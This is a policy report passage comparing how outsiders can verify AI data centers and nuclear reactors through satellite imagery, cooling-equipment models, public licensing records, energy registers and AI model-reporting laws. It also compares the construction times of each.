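Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook the outdoor units for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They suspected a mistake because this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They might well have believed an estimate that was only 30 percent too high.

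The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. That forecast is reasonable for companies trying to build cheaply, but a government that wanted to hide a data center might accept a less efficient design.

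### Comparing images with announcements

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images can add to official information at two sites. One was a data center that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on the site, which would have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms that ground had been broken, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

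Khazna's next progress report was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations. Images from late May and June show what are probably concrete slabs covering a dark foundation layer, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The company had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said an "initial project phase" would be completed in December 2026. The later date fits the images much better, since work on the roof was still under way in November 2025.

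The other site was Colossus, the first of xAI's large data centers in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. The Federation found a third in an October 2025 image and estimated its capacity at about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the same size as the larger one. This estimate matches the utility's plan to supply another 150 megawatts, but the utility had announced that plan five months before the image was taken, so the match is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than a successful prediction would have been.

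The images were more useful for counting gas turbines. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines to generate its own electricity, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 at the site by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and officials approved 15 permanent ones by July. A satellite image from October shows 12. This is close to the simplest kind of arms control verification, in which a rule limits the number of large outdoor objects and anyone with a clear enough picture can count them. The discovery depended on a flight commissioned for the purpose, which would be much harder to arrange over a rival country, but the Federation says satellite images could also have shown the turbines.

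Epoch AI's cooling model gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus as a whole, compared with a published capacity of 300. That range is wide for a site in a city where the utility publishes its plans. The Federation's researcher had also worked on Epoch AI's images of the site, so the comparison is not fully independent confirmation of Epoch AI's method.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

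Outside analysts have fewer documents about data centers in China, so they rely more on images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, built it in three separate zones with almost identical three-story buildings.

The buildings differed in their cooling equipment. Those in the northern zone had few or no cooling towers, and the equipment there had not changed for at least six months. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that these buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. They counted four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones.

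They also found evidence that the cooling was running. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above at least one tower. In others, some of the fans have colored "ghosts", which are a sign of movement. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. By August 2026 Epoch AI had seen signs of operation at three of the four buildings. Like the flowing water at China's breeder reactor, a turning fan suggests that equipment is on but doesn't show how hard it is working. Epoch AI also had only seven high-resolution images of the site, which show a few moments over a long period.

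Satellites supply only part of the final estimate:

| Step | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible IT power of the four buildings | 286 MW | Satellite images and the cooling model |
| After allowing for empty racks | About 216 MW | A reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole district |
| The three buildings in operation | 170 MW | Moving fans and other signs in images |
| Chips in those three buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's sales, with a four-month delay before use |
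| Compute | 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000) | Huawei's information on chip speed |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses an occupancy rate that lowers its power estimate by about a quarter, although overhead images can't show how full the racks are. The same page estimates that the fourth building will open in December 2026, based partly on a local government notice that the building had completed a filing in September.

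The type of chip matters even more. At Horinger, 170 megawatts supports 81,000 H100e, or about 2,100 watts for each. Epoch AI recently raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e, which makes it the largest known site by both measures. That is only about 845 watts for each H100e. If Horinger secretly held chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the published interval, and its buildings and fans could look the same.

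There is no sign that Huawei has done this, and a chip designer has good reasons to fill its flagship data center with its own products. But the estimate that Horinger has about 5 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 depends on assuming that Huawei used its own chips, as well as on the images. Ownership can be less clear at other Chinese sites. Only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, according to Cottier and Bye. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one of them has 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns them.

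### How much is missing

Epoch AI estimates what share of the world's compute is at the sites it tracks, using chip sales to work out the world total. On December 3, 2026, it put that share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025 the figure was 15 percent, according to 404 Media.

At the midpoint estimate, a little less than half of the world's AI compute is on Epoch AI's list. A verifier would care more about how much could be missing, which is very uncertain given the width of the interval. The untracked compute is about a quarter as large as the tracked compute if coverage is 79 percent, and more than twice as large if coverage is 30 percent. The 99 sites on the list have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If the rest of the world's AI chips use as much power per unit of compute, they need between 4 and 37 gigawatts, as much as three to 29 sites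 the size of Colossus 2.

If a treaty limited a country's total compute, a verifier who assumed 46 percent coverage could easily accuse a compliant country or clear one that was cheating. Sharper satellite images alone would not narrow the interval much, because it comes largely from uncertainty about things satellites don't measure, including how many chips companies have sold and which chips are in which buildings.

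Data centers that Epoch AI does not track are not necessarily hidden. The group looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some of the missing sites are probably well known locally, and a government with its own satellites and intelligence services should be able to find more than a small research group can.

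The gaps are unlikely to be evenly spread, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites in September 2026, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps them, noted that only three were in China. Globaia attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) say they have mapped more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds in China, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells this data, so it has an interest in the claim. Still, its work suggests that a larger and better-funded search can find many more buildings. SemiAnalysis also reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the national total, which a treaty might limit, is especially uncertain.

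### The dispute over satellite evidence

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarizes their argument, replies that analysts can still use images to verify visible infrastructure and construction progress and to estimate capacity broadly.

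In its reply, the Federation concedes that ordinary satellite images cannot show chips, and it describes calculations from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use. It suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks a building will have. That might help estimate the number of chips, but this was not tried at either of the study's two sites.

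Epoch AI has since made a stronger case for satellites than the Federation's reply did, by publishing power estimates for dozens of sites with a stated margin of error. However, those estimates are for capacity, and actual consumption is usually well below it. Epoch's chip counts also rely heavily on sales data, much as Heim and Pilz would have expected. Their doubts are therefore a serious objection to using satellites alone to enforce a limit on chips or compute. Those doubts matter much less for a rule against building very large data centers, where an error of a factor of 1.4 might be acceptable if the limit were low enough.

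### What thermal images add

Thermal images might help show how much power a data center actually uses, which is one of the things Heim and Pilz thought was missing. A busy site gives off more heat than an idle one, but the difference is hard to measure from orbit.

The best independent evidence comes from a study of 12 data centers near Tokyo, described in Harper (2026), *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. The study used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare the data centers with control sites. After a data center opened, the local ground temperature during the day fell by 1.8 to 2.2 degrees Celsius, because the roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to notice, the warming was minimal. An analyst searching daytime images for a warm patch could therefore overlook a data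 center.

An earlier study claimed that data centers warm the land by about 2 degrees on average, at distances of up to 10 kilometers. According to the new research, that much warming would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites can release. Simple arithmetic also makes the claim look unlikely. If a 100-megawatt data center spread its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers, each square meter would receive about 0.3 watts, compared with roughly 1,000 watts from strong midday sun.

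The heat is far more concentrated at the site. The Ajman data center is designed for 100 megawatts on 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 watts per square meter. A thermal camera with small enough pixels should be able to detect hot equipment, especially at night, although much of the heat leaves in moving air and does not warm the roof.

Most of the evidence so far on thermal imaging of data centers comes from SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a Bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, compared with 100 meters for Landsat 9's thermal images. The space industry publication Payload reports that SatVu is offering such images to investors to help them learn when a data center first comes online, possibly before its owner announces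 it. The camera on that satellite later failed. SatVu launched another satellite in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center is operating and what kind of cooling it has. Drones can get much closer than satellites, but they would normally need the host country's permission, as would an antineutrino detector beside a reactor.

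Even a precise measurement of heat would not show what the chips were doing. A watt of Bitcoin mining produces the same heat as a watt of AI training, so an analyst would need other evidence to tell them apart. Rockdale's biggest Bitcoin mine, for example, uses about 700 megawatts, more than all but a few AI data centers.

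## Public records of reactors and of AI data centers

Satellites can show a nuclear power station's cooling towers and the steam rising from them. An outsider can learn most other facts about a civil reactor in the United States by reading its records. A company needs a federal license to build and run a power reactor, and most of its application, the government's review and the later inspection reports are public. An AI data center needs no such license. Its owner deals with separate offices for buildings, air, water and electricity, which have little reason to ask about chips.

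### The documents behind Vogtle 3 and 4

The Vogtle nuclear power station, near Waynesboro, Georgia, has four reactors. The two newest, Units 3 and 4, entered commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, but their public record began many years earlier.

One of the early documents was a site permit, issued on August 26, 2009, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civil reactors (NRC, 2011). Such a permit is valid for 20 years and settles many questions about whether a site suits a reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Plant Vogtle Gets NRC's Early Site Permit*. Vogtle's was the first to specify a reactor design, the Westinghouse AP1000.

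The Southern Nuclear Operating Company had already applied for the main license, which covers construction and operation, on March 28, 2008. NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* lists the parts of the application. The longest is usually the safety analysis report, which describes the plant in detail and explains how it would cope with accidents. Other parts cover the owners' finances, the environment, emergency planning and the reactors' operating limits. The application also lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. In October 2009 the company asked for permission to start some work early, including the steel reinforcement and concrete under the reactor buildings.

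The NRC's staff sent the company two rounds of questions and published its final safety evaluation in August 2011, after an independent committee of experts had reviewed the work. In a parallel environmental review, the staff published a draft statement in September 2010, took public comments and published the final version the following spring. Opponents challenged the application in legal proceedings. The commissioners then questioned the staff and the company at a two-day hearing, which US law requires even if nobody objects. They approved the license in February 2012, almost four years after the application.

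Once a reactor is running, records become much more frequent. Every morning between 4 and 8 a.m., the NRC collects the power level of each reactor in the country. NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for June 26, 2026* (2026) lists Vogtle 3 and 4 at 100 percent, a Pennsylvania reactor at 79 percent because of a grid restriction, and a Texas reactor at zero since a forced outage on June 18. The reports also identify refueling outages. NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for May 17, 2026* (2026) gives April 27 as the start of one at Limerick 1, in Pennsylvania, whereas an analyst watching North Korea has to infer such a date from water and steam.

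That May report came out on a Sunday. By November, the reports appeared only from Monday to Friday, according to NukeWorker's *Vogtle 4*, a page that reuses the data. An outsider could still learn that Vogtle 4 was at full power on November 25, the day before Thanksgiving.

Operators must also report certain events within hours. Vogtle 3 shut down automatically at 1:28 p.m. on July 9, 2023, while still in testing, and NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023) records that the company notified NRC at 4:57 p.m. This met the four-hour limit for such shutdowns, which NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025) cites in another case.

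These duties helped outsiders learn about a later shutdown at the same reactor, on September 17, 2024. Georgia Power, the station's largest owner, would not say when the reactor would restart, citing "competitive reasons," The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. But the newspaper could already see from an event notice that a valve had stuck open, and from the daily status that the reactor was still at zero power. Martino's *Unit 3 Licensee Event Report 2024-003-00* gave the operator's fuller account of what appears to be the same incident, and NRC inspectors reviewed that account before closing the matter. Inspectors also publish regular reports on the whole station, and released the second of 2026, NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2026), on July 17.

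### Who wanted these records

Nobody created these documents for arms control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes the NRC responsible for safety, so the agency requires a safety analysis and prompt reports of shutdowns. A separate environmental law requires the environmental statement. Nuclear liability law requires operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident at any American plant, so insurers and other operators have an interest in how well each plant performs.

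Reactors' finances and electricity output produce more records. Georgia's utility regulator decides how much of Vogtle's cost Georgia Power can recover from its customers, and during construction the company had to file a progress report every six months. Grid operators need to know how much power to expect from each reactor, and they notice immediately if one stops supplying a thousand megawatts.

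A false record would be hard to maintain because so many people use the records for different purposes. The NRC labels the daily status reports "unevaluated information provided by the facility", so a company could send in a wrong number. But the number would have to agree with the electricity reaching the grid, the revenue in the company's accounts and the observations of the NRC's on-site inspectors.

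Public reactor records are of limited use to a nuclear inspector because they are made for other purposes. The status report for Vogtle 4 gives the reactor's power to the nearest percent but does not account for any of its fuel assemblies. For safeguards, the report would be useful mainly for its refueling dates.

### How PRIS works

The IAEA's Power Reactor Information System (PRIS) lists the world's power reactors, with each one's location, owner, operator, design and milestone dates, such as the start of construction. It also contains monthly figures for electricity production and losses going back to 1970, according to the IAEA's *What is PRIS*. Anyone can look up the basic statistics, and registered users can get more detailed reports. A new public data browser has made searching easier.

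The IAEA relies on official sources in 38 countries for this information, according to its *Powering progress with data*. Each government nominates liaison officers and data providers, who often work for the companies that run the plants and who enter the data through a website. The agency's administrators verify and approve the entries before using them in reports. But the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) states that the submitting organization is solely responsible for the data's accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The administrators would probably miss a false number if it were plausible, though they can catch an impossible one.

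PRIS is therefore closer to a set of national declarations than to an inspectorate's findings. At the system's 50th anniversary, an IAEA official described it as a strength that all the information comes from member states. The article on that anniversary added that every country with power reactors was consistently submitting data. That changed during the war in Ukraine, and when the agency published its 2025 edition, it still had no operating data for Ukrainian reactors for 2022 to 2024.

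Russia's Kursk II plant, about 60 km from the front line, is a more troubling case because PRIS has data on it, but some of the data is probably wrong. PRIS dates the start of construction of Unit 3 to January 31, 2026. *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* (Gorchakov, 2026) argues for December 24, 2025. A photograph of the ceremony shows the regional governor signing a helmet with an unfinished date, "24.X". The month is in Roman numerals, so it could be October, November or December, but only the December date fits the cold, clear, snowless weather in the pictures. An article from a division of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, later confirmed that workers had poured the first concrete in December.

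The entry appeared in PRIS only in mid-March, almost twelve weeks after the probable date. Gorchakov attributes the secrecy to the risk of attack, and questions whether anyone outside Russia checks what Rosatom submits. In April he found that PRIS listed a Belarusian power station as being in the Chinese city of Wenzhou. Such delays and errors do little harm to a register of reactors, because reactors take years to build and satellites can photograph them in the meantime. An AI training run, however, could start and finish before a similarly delayed entry appeared in a register.

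### What counts as under construction

PRIS and independent trackers publish different totals even for reactors that nobody is hiding. The IAEA's *Under Construction* table, which draws on PRIS, listed 63 reactors on January 17, 2026. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026) counted 66 on January 1. The totals are close only because two larger differences partly cancel out.

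| Reactors under construction, January 2026 | PRIS | World Nuclear Industry Status Report |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29 | 36 |
| South Korea | 2 | 3 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Japan and Ukraine | 6 | 0 |
| All other countries | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 63 | 66 |

Whether the six projects in the third row count as under construction depends on the definition. The IAEA's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* defines construction as starting with the first major placement of concrete for the base of the reactor building and ending when the reactor first connects to the grid. The glossary has a separate category for suspended construction, but PRIS kept these six projects in its main list. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report leaves out sites where work has stopped.

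In the other rows, PRIS listed nine fewer reactors, seven of them in China, probably because of a delay in reporting. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* (2025) already listed 37 reactors under construction in China in December 2025. Its world total was 73, or 66 without the same six projects and a Russian reactor that connected to the grid on December 31.

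Such totals also go out of date quickly. By mid-November 2026, the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* listed 82 reactors under construction, nine more than the association had counted the previous December. Work on three of them, all in China, had begun between October 31 and November 10.

Broader definitions of construction change the count more. Power Magazine's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of an American industry group counted eight reactors under construction in North America, and it mentions recent groundbreakings in Tennessee and Wyoming. The World Nuclear Association, like PRIS, counts construction from the first concrete, not from groundbreaking. It lists only one North American start between March and mid-November, at Darlington in Canada in late June. Global Energy Monitor, which runs another reactor database, includes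 site preparation in its construction category.

A reactor's official status can be precisely defined and still not suit an inspector's needs. According to PRIS, the first reactor at Kursk II began a chain reaction on May 22, 2025, but did not connect to the grid until December 31. For those seven months it was officially under construction, even though it contained nuclear fuel and could produce plutonium. Grid connection matters to people who study electricity supply, but safeguards inspectors need to know about a reactor before its fuel arrives.

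### What stays secret

The public can't read everything about Vogtle either. The NRC withholds the part of the application that contains the security plan and another part that contains other sensitive information. US law calls such security details "safeguards information", a term unrelated to IAEA safeguards. A list of guard posts and alarms could help a terrorist, so it is much more dangerous to publish than a description of the cooling system.

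Military reactors are mostly outside this system. The NRC does not license the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. PRIS covers only power stations, which are already the easiest nuclear facilities to see. It would not list a reactor that only makes plutonium for bombs, such as the one Syria built at Al Kibar, even if the owner declared it. It also does not cover enrichment or reprocessing plants. States report on nuclear material in their civil programs to the IAEA through a separate system, and the agency keeps those reports confidential.

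### American licensing since 2025

The American record is also changing. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency expected to have them ready by the November 23, 2026 deadline. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed March 2027 as the date for at least one final rule.

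Several of the changes affect what outsiders can learn. In June 2026, NRC (2026) announced that it was moving the mandatory hearing to the start of the licensing process and focusing it on public engagement. At Vogtle the hearing came at the end, when the safety and environmental reviews were complete and the commissioners could question their conclusions. An early hearing lets the public speak sooner, but its transcript cannot include questioning about reviews that the staff has not yet done. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) made the accompanying rule changes, which took effect on May 15. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), they removed a requirement for specific environmental findings at these hearings.

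Opponents may also have less time to build a case, because in March 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a faster schedule for the hearings where they can challenge an application. These hearings produce public evidence, since each side has to answer the other's experts. Separately from the executive order, the agency has expanded the list of routine licensing actions that need no individual environmental review, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* describes.

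The NRC has also proposed a rule for reviewing reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorized. The September timeline scheduled the final version for November 4. If the NRC relies on the other department's work instead of repeating it, the public file may contain less of the original analysis. What the public could see would then depend largely on whether that department publishes its own review.

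The NRC has also changed its rule on withholding documents. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), it did so without inviting public comment, even though the change appeared to affect the public interest.

Despite all this, American reactors are still easy to find and follow. The NRC still publishes their power levels and reports of unusual events. Outsiders could lose more information about the years before a reactor starts. For Vogtle, the file from those years gave them a detailed account of what the company planned and why the government thought it was safe.

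### Local permits for data centers

An American data center first needs local land use approval and building permits, which can show the size of the buildings and the dates of construction. Its backup generators burn diesel, so it also needs an air permit, which usually lists the number and size of the engines. For example, fifty generators of 3 megawatts each could support a load of up to 150 megawatts. The data center's total load may be lower if some generators are spares, or higher if some of the computing equipment has no backup.

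Water records can be more informative, because they can show use as well as capacity. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. When the dispute ended in December 2022, the city released figures showing that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. If all of that water had evaporated, it would have carried away an average of about 100 megawatts of heat. The real figure was lower, since some cooling water goes down the drain. A yearly water total still sets an upper limit on evaporative cooling for the whole year, which can't be worked out from a satellite image of cooling fans.

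The city's resistance was not unusual. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they share their plans, and some apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, as Google did in Omaha. They have ordinary business reasons for this. A landowner who knows the buyer is Google may raise the price, and a competitor may learn when new capacity will open. Georgia Power had a similar reason to keep the Vogtle 3 shutdown quiet, but federal reporting rules had already made it public. The operator of a data center that stops work for a week has no duty to tell anyone except, perhaps, its customers.

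Public records laws also vary by state, as 404 Media notes, so two identical data centers can leave quite different records. Even a complete set of permits may not identify the company that uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular site is sometimes secret. The permit holder might be a subsidiary of a landlord whose tenant rents the chips to another company.

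### The turbines at Colossus

The gas turbines at xAI's data centers show that equipment can operate long before it appears in a permit. The company began installing turbines at the first Colossus site, in Memphis, in 2024, and treated them as temporary equipment that could operate for up to 364 days without an air permit. The county health department did not issue a permit for 15 permanent turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, until July 2025, months after 35 were found there during a flight. Anyone who relied on air permits would have been unaware for about a year that one of the world's largest AI data centers was generating its own electricity.

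An analyst studying xAI's Colossus 2 data center has to search records in two states, because the company put turbines for it across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests, in notes quoted by 404 Media, that xAI may have wanted faster approval. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines there in March 2026, but xAI had already been running others that it classed as temporary.

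The permits state how much pollution the turbines may emit and how much electricity they can generate. But Colossus also takes electricity from the grid, so the site can use more than the turbines can supply. Air regulators don't need to know which chips the electricity will power.

### Energy registers in America, Europe and China

The US Energy Information Administration requires power plants with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt to report their generation, and it publishes the results for each plant. These results include Vogtle because it sells electricity, but there is no equivalent entry for Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which buys it. The data center's utility knows how much electricity it uses, but utilities normally keep customers' bills private.

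The same agency surveys energy use in commercial buildings, but only every several years and from a sample, and it keeps respondents' identities confidential. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. These could improve estimates of the industry's electricity use, but a treaty verifier would still need figures for named sites, which statistical agencies generally promise not to publish.

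The European Union has gone further. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database. This threshold is very low compared with the sites that analysts track by satellite. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 500 kilowatts would support only about 600 H100 equivalents. The first reports were due in September 2024, and operators now report by May 15 each year. Each report includes the site's owner, operator, location, floor area, IT power, energy consumption and water use.

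The EU's reporting system for data centers would be a good start for an AI version of PRIS, but the public cannot read the entries for individual sites. Under the directive, operators must publish information about their sites, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. A 2024 regulation set up the reporting system. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, but it and the member states keep the figures for individual data centers confidential. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

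The database is also limited for AI verification because it covers the capacity of servers in general, not the number and type of AI chips. A bank's data center and a training cluster could have the same IT power and similar energy use. European officials would at least know where both were and how much electricity each had consumed. American officials have no single register where they can look this up.

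In China, companies file investment projects with local planning authorities, and large users of electricity also go through an energy review. Local governments publish some of the results. One of these notices helped Epoch AI estimate the opening date of the Huawei building at Horinger. But the notices come from many different offices, and a filing shows only that a company has registered a project, which it might later delay, change or abandon. Outsiders have no national list of AI data centers to check the notices against.

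### Laws that register models and developers

Newer laws require AI companies to report on their models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The second condition is important because, if the two weeks began only when a developer reached the threshold, it could finish training long before the notice was due. A site with 100,000 H100e running at 40 percent of its peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in about three days, and Colossus 2 would take less than five hours.

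The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to calculate training compute. One starts with the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × average utilization

The other starts with the model. For a common type of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data:

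Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. In principle, an official with both sets of figures could check one against the other. A developer that understated its training time would also have to explain how it trained such a large model so quickly. But all the inputs come from the developer, so it could alter them consistently. Independent records of the chips or electricity used would make that harder.

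Developers must also keep technical documentation, including training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the documentation itself can remain confidential. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026.

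California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That many operations would take a month on 100,000 H100e at the same utilization, or about two days on Colossus 2. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

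SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports, or the summaries of risks from internal use, through California's open records law. The office's first annual summary of anonymized incident information is due in January 2027.

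China has required public chatbots and similar services to register with the Cyberspace Administration since 2023. The agency's published lists include each service's name, provider and location, but not its training compute. A model that a company uses only internally would not appear on them.

None of these laws connects a model to the building where a company trained it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer. It told companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100e), including its location and total capacity, and any training run above 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

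A government that combined such a register with energy data for each site could compare a company's account of its training with the electricity its data centers used. At present, some of these records do not exist, and different organizations hold the others.

| Record | Who reports | To whom | How often | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor license application | Company planning the reactor | NRC | Once, with revisions | Mostly, but not security plans |
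| US reactor power status | Reactor operator | NRC | Daily, at least on weekdays | Yes |
| US reactor event notice | Reactor operator | NRC | Often within 4 or 8 hours of an event | Usually |
| PRIS | Data providers that governments nominate | IAEA | Monthly production figures, other data as it changes | Basic statistics, with more for registered users |
| US power plant data | Plants of at least 1 MW | Energy Information Administration | Monthly or yearly | Yes, by plant |
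| US air permit for generators or turbines | Owner or operator, sometimes through a subsidiary | State or local air regulator | Before installation, unless exempt, and at renewal | Usually |
| EU data center database | Operators with at least 500 kW of IT power | European Commission, directly or through a member state | Yearly | Only national and EU totals |
| Chinese project filing | Company investing in the project | Local planning authority | Before construction | In part |
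| EU AI Act notification | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Within two weeks for each model | A list of models, but not the full documentation |
| SB 53 model report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The public | At each release | Yes |
| SB 53 incident report | The same developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are at risk | Only anonymous summaries |
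| SB 53 internal risk summary | Those developers with revenue above $500 million | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | No |

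## How fast reactors and AI data centers are built

Recent power reactors have taken five to seventeen years to build, so outsiders had many chances to notice them before they began operating. The largest AI data centers take roughly one to four years, and their owners can add chips to a finished site within months.

### From first concrete to the grid

The World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance* gives the time from first concrete to grid connection for the seven reactors that connected in 2024.

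| Reactor | Country | First concrete | Months to grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 1 | China | October 2019 | 61 |
| Shidaowan Guohe One 1 | China | June 2019 (estimate) | 64 |
| Fangchenggang 4 | China | December 2016 | 87 |
| Barakah 4 | United Arab Emirates | July 2015 | 103 |
| Vogtle 4 | United States | November 2013 | 123 |
| Kakrapar 4 | India | November 2010 | 158 |
| Flamanville 3 | France | December 2007 | 204 |

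The mean construction time is 114 months, or nine and a half years. The three Chinese reactors averaged 71 months and the other four averaged 147. Three more reactors were connected to the grid in 2025, and they took between 62 months (in China) and 163 months (in India) to build, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

Ten reactors are a small sample, but longer records are consistent with it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026), cites an average construction time of six years in China between 2012 and 2021, compared with about nine worldwide. An analysis summarized by the construction magazine ENR puts Europe's median after the 1986 Chernobyl accident at 13 years. Chinese companies also built six reactors in Pakistan in five and a half to six years each, according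 to the Breakthrough Institute's *China's Impressive Rate of Nuclear Construction*.

The fastest build times matter more to a verifier than the average, because a state in a hurry would try to match them. The fastest large power reactor in these records took about five years to build, which is long enough for a verifier to notice even an unannounced reactor. China never gave a date for the first concrete at Shidaowan Guohe One 1, so the World Nuclear Association estimated it from satellite images. The reactor connected to the grid more than five years after the estimated date.

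The warning time is even longer in the United States. The license application for Vogtle 4 came more than five years before the first concrete was poured and almost 16 years before the reactor was connected to the grid.

Reactors also tend to finish late. Flamanville 3, for example, was 12 years late. In *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025*, Schneider, Hazemann and colleagues (2025) found delays in at least six of the 11 countries building reactors. At the start of 2025, the industry expected 13 reactors to connect to the grid that year, but only four did by Schneider and colleagues' count, which includes one more Chinese reactor than the association's.

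### Why reactors take so long

Licensing adds years, but in the United States most of them come before the first concrete is poured, so licensing only partly explains why Vogtle 4 took 123 months to build. During construction, the license matters mainly because the builder has to prove that the work matches the approved design. The builder must keep records of where safety-related concrete and steel came from and how they performed in tests, and inspectors examine important welds with X-rays or ultrasound. In 2019 the French regulator told the builder of Flamanville 3 to repair eight faulty welds where steam pipes pass through the containment wall, and the reactor reached the grid five years later.

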